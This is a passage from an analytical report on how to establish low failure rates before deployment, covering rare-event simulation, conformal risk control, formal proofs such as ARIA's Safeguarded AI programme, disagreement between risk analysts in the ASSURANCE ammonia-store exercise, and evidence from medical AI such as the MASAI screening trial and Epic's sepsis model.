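2. Raise β until the average weight of the runs, relative to the previous stage, falls to a chosen fraction such as one tenth.
3. Copy runs at random in proportion to their new weights, so that near-failures multiply and very safe runs drop out.
4. Move each copy to different conditions in a series of small steps. The steps use the slope of the score to look for failures, while the rules of the sampling keep the copies in the proportions that the weights require.
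5. Train a neural network to map the runs onto a standard bell curve. This makes neighbouring stages overlap more, which improves the estimate of the ratio between them.
6. Repeat from step 2 until a large enough share of the runs fail.

The estimated probability of failure is the product of the ratios between stages and the share of runs that fail in the last stage. With four ratios of 0.1 and a final share of 0.4, the estimate is 0.00004, or 1 in 25,000. None of the five numbers is small, so the analyst can estimate each from a moderate number of runs.

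Sinha and colleagues compared their method with random sampling on six problems whose failure probabilities ranged from about 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 280,000. Both methods used the same number of simulator runs, typically between 50,000 and 100,000. The squared error of random sampling is inversely proportional to the number of runs, so we can calculate from the published errors how many runs it would need to match their method's accuracy. We calculate that it would need about 230 times as many for an artificial mathematical problem, 108 and 11 times for two rocket designs, 8 and 5 times for two car-racing programs, and 2.6 times for a small car climbing a hill. These ratios are rough because they come from ten repetitions of each experiment.

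The method isn't always better than random sampling. On the artificial problem, random sampling was more efficient when failures were more common than about 1 in 1,000. On the hill problem, adaptive multilevel splitting, an established rare-event method, had more than twice the squared error of random sampling.

The two racing programs had almost identical average scores, 903 and 899, but the one with the higher average had disastrous runs about 2.6 times as often. Random sampling with the same budget was not enough to determine which program was safer.

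Researchers have also built accelerated driving tests. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles, describes training simulated traffic on data that keeps dangerous moments, such as another driver running a red light, but omits long stretches of uneventful driving. *TeraSim* (2025) reports that a traffic simulator using this technique estimates collision rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. A speed-up of that size would reduce 300 million miles to between 3,000 and 300,000. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) also draws its test scenarios from a deliberately dangerous environment.

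To get a real-world rate from such a test, the analyst has to correct for how much the simulator exaggerates the frequency of dangerous events. If it makes red-light runners 1,000 times as common as they are on real roads, a crash with one of them counts as a thousandth of a crash. The correction requires knowing how common red-light runners really are. TeraSim's developers adjust the frequency of dangerous events until the simulated accident rate agrees with real statistics, but the total can match even when some kinds of event are too common and others too rare. A driverless car may also fail in situations that people handle easily, and those situations seldom appear in crash data.

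Suppose one kind of event causes half of the simulated failures but is ten times as common in reality as in the simulator. The true failure rate is then 5.5 times the estimate. Running more simulations would narrow the margin of error but would not correct the estimate. Sinha and colleagues assumed that the user already knows the distribution of conditions, so they measured how much faster their method estimates the simulator's failure rate, not how close that rate is to the real one.

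### Calibrating on real cases

Conformal risk control needs no simulator. It uses real cases with known answers, and it adjusts how cautious a system is until the expected error is low enough. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, assume that the system has a setting λ, and that raising λ never makes the loss on any case larger. For the weld software, λ could control how readily it reports a crack, and the loss could be 1 for a missed crack and 0 for a detected one. Given n cracked welds, the user chooses the lowest λ for which

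(n/(n + 1)) × R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

Here R(λ) is the average loss on the n cases, B is the largest possible loss, and α is the highest expected loss the user will accept. The formula is equivalent to adding one imaginary case with the worst possible result and requiring the average loss over all n + 1 cases to be no more than α.

The expected loss on the next case is then at most α, provided that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The next case could then equally have been any of the n + 1, so its expected loss depends on their average loss. Including the imaginary worst case keeps that average at or below α whatever the next case turns out to be. The argument needs no assumption about how the software works.

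For a limit of 1 percent on a loss between 0 and 1, the term B/(n + 1) exceeds the limit unless n is at least 99. With 99 cracked welds, the software must catch them all at the chosen setting. With 999, it may miss up to nine. With 98, no setting meets the condition, so the method uses the most cautious one, at which the software could report every weld as cracked. The 64 cracked welds in the study by Di Francesco and colleagues are too few to support a limit below 1 in 65. A limit of one in a billion would take almost a billion cases, so conformal risk control has the same problem that makes testing impractical for aircraft.

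Testing alone needs 299 trials without a miss to show with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is at most 1 percent. Conformal risk control needs a third as many because its guarantee is weaker. It limits the average miss rate over all the calibration sets the user might have drawn, so the rate for the user's own set can be above the limit. If the user picks the lowest setting that catches all 99 cracks, we calculate a 37 percent chance that the true miss rate is above 1 percent, and a 5 percent chance that it is above 3 percent. A regulator approving one particular product may want the stronger guarantee.

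Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on software that outlines polyps in images of the gut. They calibrated it on 1,000 images to miss no more than 10 percent of the polyp area on average, and tested it on another 781. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it missed an average of 9.87 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The result confirms the mathematics, but the random splits made the calibration and test images exchangeable. A hospital that buys the software has no assurance that images of its own patients are exchangeable with the calibration images.

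The method requires that more caution never increase the loss, which also excludes some natural measures of risk. When the weld software reports more cracks, it misses fewer but causes more needless repairs, so total cost can rise. For such losses, Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that the method's expected loss can be close to the worst possible. Users can substitute a pessimistic version of the loss, but this works well only if the original rarely rises with caution. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) attempts to provide guarantees for these cases.

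Distribution shift removes the guarantee altogether. Suppose the weld software misses 0.5 percent of cracks on images from a new X-ray machine and 10 percent on images from an old one. If 5 percent of the calibration images come from the old machine, the overall miss rate is 0.975 percent, within a 1 percent limit. At a site where the old machine takes half the images, the miss rate is 5.25 percent, even though the software is the same and was calibrated correctly.

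Angelopoulos and colleagues derived a limit on the damage. With a shift, the expected loss is at most

α + B × (TV₁ + TV₂ + … + TVₙ)

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that calibration and field conditions give to any event. With 99 calibration cases and a distance of 0.01 for each, the limit rises from 0.01 to 1, which is no limit at all on a loss that cannot exceed 1. If the cases are independent and the loss is never negative, a simpler argument gives α + B × TV, or 0.02. Even then, a shift of one percentage point may double the risk. For a target of one in a billion, a shift of one in a billion could double it, and nobody could detect a shift that small.

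A user who knows how the field differs from the calibration set can restore the guarantee by weighting the calibration cases. In the X-ray example, images from the old machine are ten times as common in the field as in the calibration set, so each would count ten times as much. The user can estimate such weights from field images without knowing which welds are cracked, as long as images that look the same are equally likely to show a crack at both sites. Angelopoulos and colleagues left a full study of estimated weights to later work. The correction works only for a shift that somebody has noticed.

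### A threshold that allows for the simulator's errors

He and colleagues propose an approach that counts the mismatch between test and field as part of the risk. They call it provable probabilistic safety, and they intend it for robots, vehicles and other machines under the control of AI. A machine is ready for large-scale deployment when its developers can prove that

E[f(x)] < θ

Here f(x) is 1 if the machine fails in scenario x and 0 otherwise, so the left side is its failure rate over all the scenarios it will meet. He and colleagues call this rate the residual risk, and θ is the acceptance threshold. Developers can start with a threshold they can meet and lower it as the machine improves. A proof that the machine never fails would be better, but He and colleagues consider such a proof impractical for something as complex as a driverless car.

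The proposed proof has two parts. For some scenarios, developers prove mathematically that the machine cannot fail. For the rest, they use a simulator and show that

simulated failure rate + sampling error + system gap + environment gap < θ

The sampling error comes from running a finite number of simulations. The system gap is the difference in failure rate caused by the simulated machine behaving differently from the real one, and the environment gap is the difference caused by the simulated surroundings behaving differently from the real ones. Ordinary rare-event simulation reduces only the sampling error.

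Suppose the threshold is 1 failure per million scenarios, the simulated rate is 0.2 and the sampling error is at most 0.1. The developers then have to show that the two gaps add up to less than 0.7 failures per million. The 3/n rule suggests that showing this with real trials alone would take more than 4 million trials without a failure. The developers used a simulator to avoid trials on that scale.

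He and colleagues acknowledge that both gaps are hard to calculate. They suggest comparing simulated with real scenarios and improving the simulator where the two differ most, but present this as a roadmap for research. They also claim that their approach is as reliable as a proof that the machine never fails. That would be true only if developers could put trustworthy limits on the gaps, so for now the formula is mainly useful for showing which quantities a developer has left out.

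He and colleagues suggest that driverless cars would be ready for wide use with a crash rate below 5 in 10 million "per population", which they report as acceptable to half the people in a survey. A rate per head depends on how much people drive as well as on how safe the cars are, so a tester would first have to convert this threshold to a rate per mile.

### Proofs about a model of the world

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a written requirement. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a version for AI. This version needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's surroundings behave and respond to its actions. It also needs a specification of which outcomes are unacceptable and how probable they are allowed to be. A proof then shows that the system meets the specification in the world model. If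 the proof comes with a certificate, other people can check it without having to find the proof themselves.

Consider a controller that drains a water tank. In the world model, the level rises by one notch each minute with probability 1/3 and falls by one with probability 2/3, and the run ends when the tank is empty. The tank starts at level 5 and overflows at level 15. The certificate is a number for each level:

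V(level) = 2^(level − 15)

V is 1 at the point of overflow. At any lower level, the average value of V one minute later is

(1/3) × 2V + (2/3) × V/2 = V

V therefore stays the same on average. If V starts at 2⁻¹⁰ and is never negative, the chance that it ever reaches 1 is at most 2⁻¹⁰, because a higher chance would push the average above 2⁻¹⁰. The controller therefore lets the tank overflow in at most about 1 run in 1,000. Checking the function takes one line of arithmetic, though finding it may take a long time.

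For complex systems, nobody can find such functions by hand. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 thesis of the programme of the same name at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes training neural networks to find them. A small, trusted program would then check them.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the programme's original, more ambitious plan, which was to build a "gatekeeper" that would allow an AI system to act only within limits proved safe. Advanced AI models would help experts write the world model and the specification, search for proofs, and train a controller whose behaviour is easy to verify. Nobody would have to trust those models, because a separately verified program would check every proof. Dalrymple noted that a proof can cover an infinite range of starting conditions, while evaluations that test prompts can try only a finite list.

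The usual objection is that the proof applies to the model, not to the real system. If a worn valve raises the chance that the tank's level goes up from 33 to 40 percent, the probability of an overflow becomes 1.5 percent, about 15 times the certified limit. If the valve raises that chance to 50 percent, the probability of an overflow is 1 in 3. The certificate is still mathematically correct in both cases, but it applies only to a tank with a good valve.

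Researchers had proved that a neural-network controller for a simulated hill-climbing car would always reach a required score from a range of starting positions, as long as the car began at rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random starting speed, and the controller failed in about 16 runs per million. The rate is low, but anyone who thought the proof covered a moving car would have expected no failures.

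One reply is to broaden the model. The function V = 1.5^(level − 15) certifies the tank for every chance of rising up to 40 percent, so it covers the worn valve, but it gives a weaker limit of about 1.7 percent, compared with 0.1 percent. Ammann wants modelling languages that can express this kind of uncertainty, where the modeller knows a range but not the probabilities within it. He and colleagues warn that models broad enough to cover every unusual case tend to produce limits too loose to be useful. A regulator who relied on them would reject many safe systems.

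Another reply is to keep checking the model while the system runs. Ammann proposes monitors that compare incoming observations with the model and report any mismatch, and she describes systems with a backup controller. Such a monitor could detect a worn valve, but only after enough readings, and the tank can overflow in ten minutes. It would also miss any harm that nobody thought to measure or include in the specification.

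Dalrymple's plan therefore relies on people to audit the world model. The audit gives critics a written list of assumptions to challenge, which a test score does not, but the objection remains. Auditing should be easiest for software, because code determines a program's behaviour much more closely than any equation describes traffic. Ammann's best evidence also comes from software. In a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, one of them a crewed helicopter.

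### ARIA's change of plan

Through the original programme, Dalrymple also hoped to persuade governments and companies to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees. He thought they might agree if the research took less than 15 years and the restricted systems meanwhile delivered more than 5 percent of the economic value of unrestricted AI. ARIA set aside £18 million of the programme's money for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning that gatekeepers would need.

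ARIA cancelled that award before choosing a recipient. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained that recent AI models had exceeded his expectations. He now thought that many of the capabilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive without ARIA's help.

Ammann's May 2026 thesis sets out the new plan. ARIA has moved the £18 million to tools for writing, storing and checking proofs. Ammann judges that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. On its current programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions", which a separate team will then attack.

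The change bears on whether anyone will require a proof before deployment. Faster progress in AI may make proofs easier to produce, but it also leaves governments less time to agree on requiring them. ARIA is now spending more on the proofs, so the change is not evidence that they don't work.

### The assumption behind each figure

| Method | What it delivers | The assumption that carries it |
|---|---|---|
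| Failure-free testing | An upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate, with 95 percent confidence | Trials are independent, the system stays the same, and test conditions match those of use |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | A limit on the failure rate, sometimes from fewer trials | The engineers' confidence before testing is justified |
| Rare-event simulation | An estimate of a small failure probability from fewer runs | The simulator reproduces the system and the frequency of dangerous conditions |
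| Conformal risk control | A setting that keeps the expected loss at or below α | Calibration and field cases are exchangeable, and more caution never increases the loss |
| Provable probabilistic safety | A failure rate below θ, with an allowance for the simulator's errors | Developers can limit the gaps between simulation and reality |
| Formal guarantee | A proven limit on the probability of a specified harm | The world model covers the real conditions, and the specification includes every harm that matters |

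## Whether independent analysts reach the same figure

Each of these methods requires an analyst to choose assumptions, and when accidents are rare, nobody can wait long enough to check the resulting figure. *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) points out that forty years without an accident is almost no evidence that a prediction of one accident in a million years was correct. We calculate that a plant with that accident rate has a 99.996 percent chance of forty accident-free years, and that a plant with a rate a thousand times higher still has a 96 percent chance.

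A more practical check is to have several teams estimate the same risk at the same plant and compare their answers. If two estimates of a frequency differ by a factor of k, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of √k or more, because on a logarithmic scale the true value must be at least half the gap away from one of them. Disagreement therefore sets a minimum size for the error, even when the true value is unknown. Agreement is weaker evidence, since teams that copy a failure rate from the same outdated handbook will agree and all be wrong. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander (2017) treat agreement between experts as necessary for accuracy but not proof of it.

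### Seven teams and one ammonia store

The European Union paid for such a comparison, called ASSURANCE, between 1998 and 2001. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven teams, one of them from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, analysed the risks of a store that supplied a fertiliser plant with ammonia, a toxic gas. The store had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes and ten pressurised tanks for 100 tonnes each, and it received ammonia by ship, truck and pipeline. The teams visited the site once, received the same documents and could question the staff, but each chose its own methods.

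Six teams estimated how often each of eleven accidents would happen. The seventh instead counted how many independent safeguards would have to fail.

The first estimates differed greatly, partly because the teams had made different assumptions about the plant. For one 10-inch pipe, one team analysed 10 metres and two others analysed 900. One team assumed the pipe was in use 20 hours a year, while others assumed it was in use all year. The organisers then gave every team the same pipe lengths, hours of use and number of deliveries, and the teams recalculated. The table gives the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest, which we calculated from the published frequencies.

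| Accident | First round | After the teams agreed on the facts |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe ruptures | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch distribution pipe ruptures | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 615 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |
| Median of all eleven accidents | 150 | 44 |

Agreeing on the facts nearly eliminated the teams' disagreement about the 10-inch pipe. Lauridsen and colleagues described the remaining spread in estimates as one to two orders of magnitude for everything except the truck's unloading arm. This somewhat understates the spread, which by their own figures exceeds a factor of 100 for four of the eleven accidents. The spread for the truck's tank grew because one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold.

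The final estimates for the truck's unloading arm ran from 1.5 in 10 million to 2.1 in 1,000 a year, so at least one team was wrong by a factor of 118 or more. Most of the spread came from a single team, and without it the ratio falls to 40. That team had split the accident into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves while still connected, a flange is defective, or somebody connects the flanges badly. Published failure rates covered only the first cause, so the team guessed the other three, and those guesses made up most of its total.

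Trucks do sometimes drive off while connected, and an analyst who relies on published failure rates may leave that out, so this high estimate can't simply be discarded as an outlier. The exercise could not show whether it or the five lower ones were closer to the truth.

Other differences remained even after the organisers had given all the teams the same facts. Teams used different databases of failure rates, or took different numbers from the same database. Only some multiplied the rates by a correction for vibration and corrosion. Lauridsen and colleagues call this "operational" uncertainty, which is variation that comes from analysts' judgement, habits, national rules and access to data rather than from gaps in scientific knowledge.

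### Agreement on the order of accidents

Despite the spread, the six teams that estimated frequencies largely agreed on which accidents were most and least likely. In the first round, four of them ranked failure of the ship's unloading arm as the most frequent. Lauridsen and colleagues reported that all six ranked failure of the truck's tank as the least frequent, although one team's published figure for the 10-inch pipe is lower than its figure for the tank. In the recalculated figures, all six put the ship's arm first, and four put the truck's tank last.

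The teams agreed less on the accidents between those extremes. By the recalculated figures, one team ranked the truck's unloading arm second of eleven accidents, and another ranked it eighth of the ten it had estimated. The team that counted safeguards nearly reversed the others' order. It ranked the truck's tank among the most likely accidents and the ship's arm among the least likely, but its method did not account for how often each safeguard fails.

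These rankings cover only frequency. Ranking by risk would also require the consequences, and the teams disagreed about those too. Their estimates of how much ammonia would evaporate if a ship's tank ruptured on the water ranged from 8 to 60 percent. Their estimates of how far the gas would remain concentrated enough to kill 1 percent of the people exposed ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. For the refrigerated tank, the teams disagreed mainly because they interpreted "catastrophic rupture" differently. Some took it to mean that the entire contents escape at once, others that the outer concrete wall holds the liquid, and one that 40 percent of the roof breaks.

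### Where people could build houses

Planners use such figures to decide what people may build near a chemical plant. Under the approach then used in France, the authorities drew a zone based on the distance at which an accident could kill. For the rupture of a pressurised tank, the zone would have extended 570 metres by one team's calculation and 3,800 metres by another's.

The Dutch approach also took frequency into account. For a new plant, the limit was a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing a person who stayed in one place all the time. The five teams with comparable results estimated the average radius of the area above this limit at 820 to 1,676 metres, which we calculate gives an area of 2.1 to 8.8 square kilometres. For existing plants, the limit was ten times higher, and the estimated radius ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres, giving an area of 0.05 to 5.4 square kilometres.

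Dutch rules also limited the number of people a single accident might kill. At a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, the limit was 10 deaths. The teams' estimates ranged from 20 to 2,000, so all of them would have judged the plant unacceptable. The organisers had invented a dense population close to the plant to make the differences between teams visible, so the result doesn't mean the real store was unacceptable. It does show that very different estimates can lead to the same decision at a deployment gate, as long as they all fall on the same side of the threshold.

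### Other comparisons of analysts

Rae and colleagues summarise three reports of earlier European benchmark exercises, in which differences of more than a factor of 1,000 were common and the largest reached a factor of a million. This evidence probably overlaps with ASSURANCE, because one of the reports is by Markert, who also helped to write up that project. In ASSURANCE, the ratio exceeded 1,000 for four of the eleven accidents at first and for two after the recalculation.

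A 1980s exercise on system reliability asked teams for estimates with error ranges. According to Lauridsen and colleagues, each team's range was much narrower than the spread between the teams. This suggests that the teams were overconfident and their estimates poorly calibrated. Rae and Alexander call an estimate calibrated if, for example, an analyst's 90 percent ranges contain the truth 90 percent of the time. A regulator who saw only one team's report could not have told from it that another competent team would disagree.

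In *Benchmark Exercise on Risk Assessment Methods*, Ham, Marangon and colleagues compared nine organisations' analyses of an imaginary hydrogen filling station. Two groups used risk charts with different scales, so their colour ratings were not comparable. One placed more than 20 scenarios in its red zone, while the other placed every scenario in its green zone, where no further precautions are necessary. Only two organisations calculated the risk to individuals and to the surrounding population, and their results differed considerably. The assumed chance that leaking hydrogen would not ignite ranged from 0 to 85 percent.

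The organisers then specified four leaks in detail. One was an 8-millimetre hole in a vessel at 450 bar, inside a container with a volume of 67.5 cubic metres. The analysts' figures for the rate and duration of the leak mostly agreed to within a factor of two, but those for the explosion pressure ranged from 0.2 to 12 bar. A pressure of 0.3 bar is enough to destroy an ordinary building. Ham and colleagues thought the difference probably came from assumptions about the container's walls. Weak walls give way early and release the pressure, while strong ones let it build up. More sophisticated simulations didn't agree with each other any better than simple formulas did.

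Analysts can disagree even about a problem that involves no chemistry. For *Analyst-to-Analyst Variability in Simulation-Based Prediction* (2017), Glickman and Romero interviewed three analysts at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States who were working on the same exercise. The analysts had four measurements of how far a loaded beam bends, and had to estimate the chance that another beam from the same factory would bend more than 0.1813 units. None of the four measurements exceeded that value. The analysts repeated the task with two more sets of four measurements.

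One analyst, a statistician, counted only whether each beam had exceeded the limit. We calculate that this method gives about a 16 percent chance of exceeding the limit for every set, with an upper bound of 44 percent. The other two assumed that the bending follows a bell curve. Using a standard allowance for the small sample, we calculate that their assumption gives chances of 5.2, 1.4 and 0.2 percent for the three sets. Four measurements are too few to test that assumption. The study was very small, and the analysts discussed their work, which may have reduced the differences. Their uncertainty ranges overlapped, unlike those in some earlier exercises.

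### Three claims about risk assessment

Rae and colleagues used this kind of evidence to test claims about quantitative risk assessment. The most ambitious claim is that the total risk figure is accurate enough to support correct decisions. They rejected it because a method that gives different analysts very different answers cannot be accurate.

Their rejection is too sweeping for cases where the threshold is so far from the estimate that even a large error wouldn't change the decision. But to recognise such a case, an analyst needs some idea of how large the error could be, and the reliability exercise suggests that analysts underestimate this.

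In 2004, Apostolakis responded to criticism in the press with a more modest claim, that attempting to quantify risk makes systems safer even if the total is wrong. According to Rae and colleagues, he deliberately did not defend the total. He argued that the numbers help engineers decide which scenarios deserve attention, combine knowledge from different disciplines, communicate with other interested parties, and see where they need more research. For example, an engineer who learns that most of the risk comes from one valve can replace it without knowing the exact risk.

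Rae and colleagues found this plausible, and they believe that good risk assessments probably help people design safer systems. They even suggested that several conflicting analyses of one plant might be worth commissioning, since each could reveal something different. But nobody had tested whether quantification improves safety more than a similar assessment without numbers would. Practitioners think it does, but they have no comparison group, so Rae and colleagues called the claim unsupported.

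The weakest claim for quantitative risk assessment is that it is of some use. Rae and colleagues accepted this as plausible but considered it a poor defence of an expensive technique, because a firm might improve safety more by spending the money on something else.

These verdicts date from 2014 and rest on few studies. Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers (2017), in *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, also observed that there is little research on the validity of risk assessment given how widely industries use it.

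Apostolakis and other defenders of the method blame many of its failures on poor practice and want independent experts to review each assessment. Rae and colleagues listed flaws for reviewers to look for, from missing documents to errors larger than the uncertainty under study. Such a review can find a forgotten cause of failure or an arithmetic mistake, but it can't supply the missing data on trucks that drive off while connected. Pasman and Rogers, in *Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment results?*, also recommend outside review, but think it can only make a result more credible, not guarantee it. They cite Graydon and Holloway, who tested twelve methods for measuring confidence in a safety case and found, for each one, an example where it gave an implausible answer.

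### Choosing designs and enforcing a threshold

We can use the ASSURANCE results to calculate roughly how well a deployment gate would work with such estimates. After the teams had agreed on the facts, the median ratio between the highest and lowest estimates was 44. Six estimates would typically spread that far if they followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with about two thirds of them within a factor of 4.5 of the middle. We generously assume that the middle is the true risk. The gate would then pass unsafe systems at the following rates.

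| True risk compared with the threshold | Chance of passing the gate |
|---|---|
| 2 times too high | 32 percent |
| 10 times too high | 6 percent |
| 100 times too high | 0.1 percent |

Such a gate would stop nearly all extremely dangerous systems, but it could not reliably judge systems close to the threshold. It would have a 47 percent chance of rejecting a system that was 10 percent safer than the threshold. It would therefore be almost useless for deciding whether to release the driverless cars that RAND considered, which were 10 percent safer than the average driver.

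Comparing two designs is easier if the same team analyses both, because errors that affect both estimates equally cancel out. Suppose a team overstates every risk by a factor of 50. It will still rank the designs correctly, but it may find that both fail an absolute threshold, such as one accident in a million years, when they should pass. A correct ranking therefore doesn't show that the estimates are accurate enough to test against such a threshold.

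Errors do not always cancel, either. In ASSURANCE, the team that guessed three extra causes of failure for the truck's unloading arm moved that accident up its ranking. If the errors in two estimates were independent and as large as in the calculation above, a team would identify the safer of two designs only 63 percent of the time if the other was twice as risky, and 86 percent of the time if it was ten times as risky. Rankings are most reliable for two designs that share most of their parts, because the analyst applies the same uncertain failure rates to both.

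### Which disagreements testing could settle in machine learning

Many of the same disagreements could arise over the software that inspects welds.

| Source of disagreement in the exercises | Equivalent for the weld software | Would testing the software more reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Length of pipe and hours of use | Number of welds, and which X-ray machine takes the images | No, but the site's records would |
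| Meaning of "catastrophic rupture" | Size of flaw that counts as a crack | No, but a written definition would |
| Choice of failure-rate database | Assumed share of cracked welds and cost of a leak | No, but data on welds and leaks would |
| Assumed bell curve | Prior for the error rates | Yes, because its influence shrinks as results accumulate |
| Guesses about causes without data | Images unlike any in the test set | Only if testers can obtain such images |

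The choice of prior alone can make analysts' estimates differ considerably. For welds that lack penetration, the uniform prior gave an estimated miss rate of 1 in 64. An analyst who gave the prior a tenth of that weight would estimate 1 in 604 from the same test results, and neither figure would be a mistake. With 6,000 flawless results, both priors would give a miss rate below 1 in 6,000. The analysts would still disagree about the exact rate, but they would probably make the same decision.

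Software is easier to test than an ammonia store because testers can run exact copies of it thousands of times at little cost. Two laboratories with the same program, images and scoring rules should measure nearly the same miss rate. But both could be wrong about the miss rate in practice, for example at a site where an old X-ray machine produces a larger share of the images than it did in the test set.

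Organisers of a useful comparison would therefore ask each team to estimate the risk at a particular site instead of a test score. The teams would receive the same software, images and site records, but would choose their own priors, costs and failure scenarios. As in ASSURANCE, the organisers could then set common assumptions about the disputed facts and ask for new estimates, to find out how much of the disagreement came from missing information and how much from judgement.

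## Medical machine learning in trials, hospitals and recall records

Hospitals have used machine-learning systems for long enough that researchers can compare developers' accuracy figures with what happened later. A regulator could decide whether to allow a system's deployment based on its accuracy in the developer's own data, its performance at hospitals that supplied none of that data, or its effect on patients. Accuracy in the developer's data is the cheapest to measure, and the effect on patients is the most expensive because it usually requires a trial in which some patients receive care with the system and others without it.

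A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Software that recognises a disease almost perfectly does not help patients whose doctors have already begun treating them, and its occasional false alarms may lead to unnecessary treatment.

Few manufacturers have tested their devices' effect on patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) reports registered trials for 34 of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. Of those trials, 28 mainly measured accuracy or another indirect outcome, and only 3 mainly measured something that matters directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness. The count may be too low, because the researchers took trial numbers from the FDA's summary of each device and could have missed trials that began after clearance. But even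 if there were ten times as many trials of outcomes that matter directly to patients, about 98 percent of the devices would have none. There are too few trials to show how often an accurate device fails to help patients.

### Breast screening in Sweden

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. The MASAI trial compared this double reading with a procedure in which software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 9 or less, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two procedures between April 2021 and December 2022. The analysis covered 53,043 women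 in the software group and 52,872 in the double-reading group, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

Radiologists using the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading, and their reading workload was 44 percent lower, according to an expert panel's report in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives interim rates of 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000 for the first 80,033 women in the trial, a difference that could have been due to chance.

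Finding more cancers is useful only if earlier treatment helps the women who have them. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years after the last one and include tumours that the radiologists missed. Gommers and colleagues found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the software group and 1.76 in the other, a ratio of 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). They had decided in advance to accept the new procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 percent, in effect a deployment gate at 1.2 times the baseline. The software passed narrowly, because the upper end of the interval was 1.18.

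The MASAI trial's result is compatible with anything from a 35 percent reduction in later diagnoses to an 18 percent increase, so it didn't establish the 12 percent reduction that the news site ecancer attributed to the software. We calculate that a trial would need nearly 1.2 million women, about eleven times as many as MASAI had, to have an 80 percent chance of confirming a true 12 percent reduction.

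Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detects, was clearly higher with the software (80.5 percent) than without it (73.8 percent), while 98.5 percent of women without cancer got a correct result in both groups. But researchers calculate sensitivity by dividing the cancers found at screening by those cancers plus the interval cancers, so finding extra tumours raises it even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. From the published rates, we calculate that the software group had about 75 more cancers detected at screening and only about 11 fewer interval cancers. About two thirds of the gain in sensitivity would have appeared even if interval cancers had not fallen.

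Most of the additional tumours would therefore probably have been found at a later screening, or never. Early treatment may help the woman, but if the tumour would never have troubled her, screening has led to treatment she didn't need, which doctors call overdiagnosis. The expert panel thought a real benefit was more likely, because most of the extra tumours were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues also counted fewer invasive interval cancers in the software group (75 compared with 89) and fewer large ones (38 compared with 48), though they reported these counts only descriptively. Longer follow-up that includes deaths would provide stronger evidence.

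In MASAI, the software found more cancers with much less work for radiologists and did no worse than the baseline on the main outcome. This is good evidence for using it where radiologists are scarce, but the software's better accuracy has not been proven to improve health.

The MASAI result also applies only to version 1.7 of a software product called Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version with version 2.1. Version 2.1 gave its top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1 percent, but both versions gave it to only about 45 percent of interval cancers. Under the MASAI rules, two radiologists would therefore read more of the mammograms that show a cancer. The update looks like an improvement, but a regulator who wanted the same quality of evidence for it would have to wait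 years for another trial.

### A sepsis score that did not carry over

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a leading American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that calculates a sepsis risk score from a patient's records, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported that its sepsis model had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. A coin toss would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63.

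At the alert level Michigan used, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18 percent of the total) but missed 1,709 (67 percent) of the 2,552 hospitalisations with sepsis. Of the 843 cases it caught, only 183 involved patients who had not received antibiotics in time, so counting every correct alert as useful would have overstated the model's usefulness more than fourfold. We calculate that staff would have had to look into about 38 flagged patients to find one who could have been treated sooner because of the alert.

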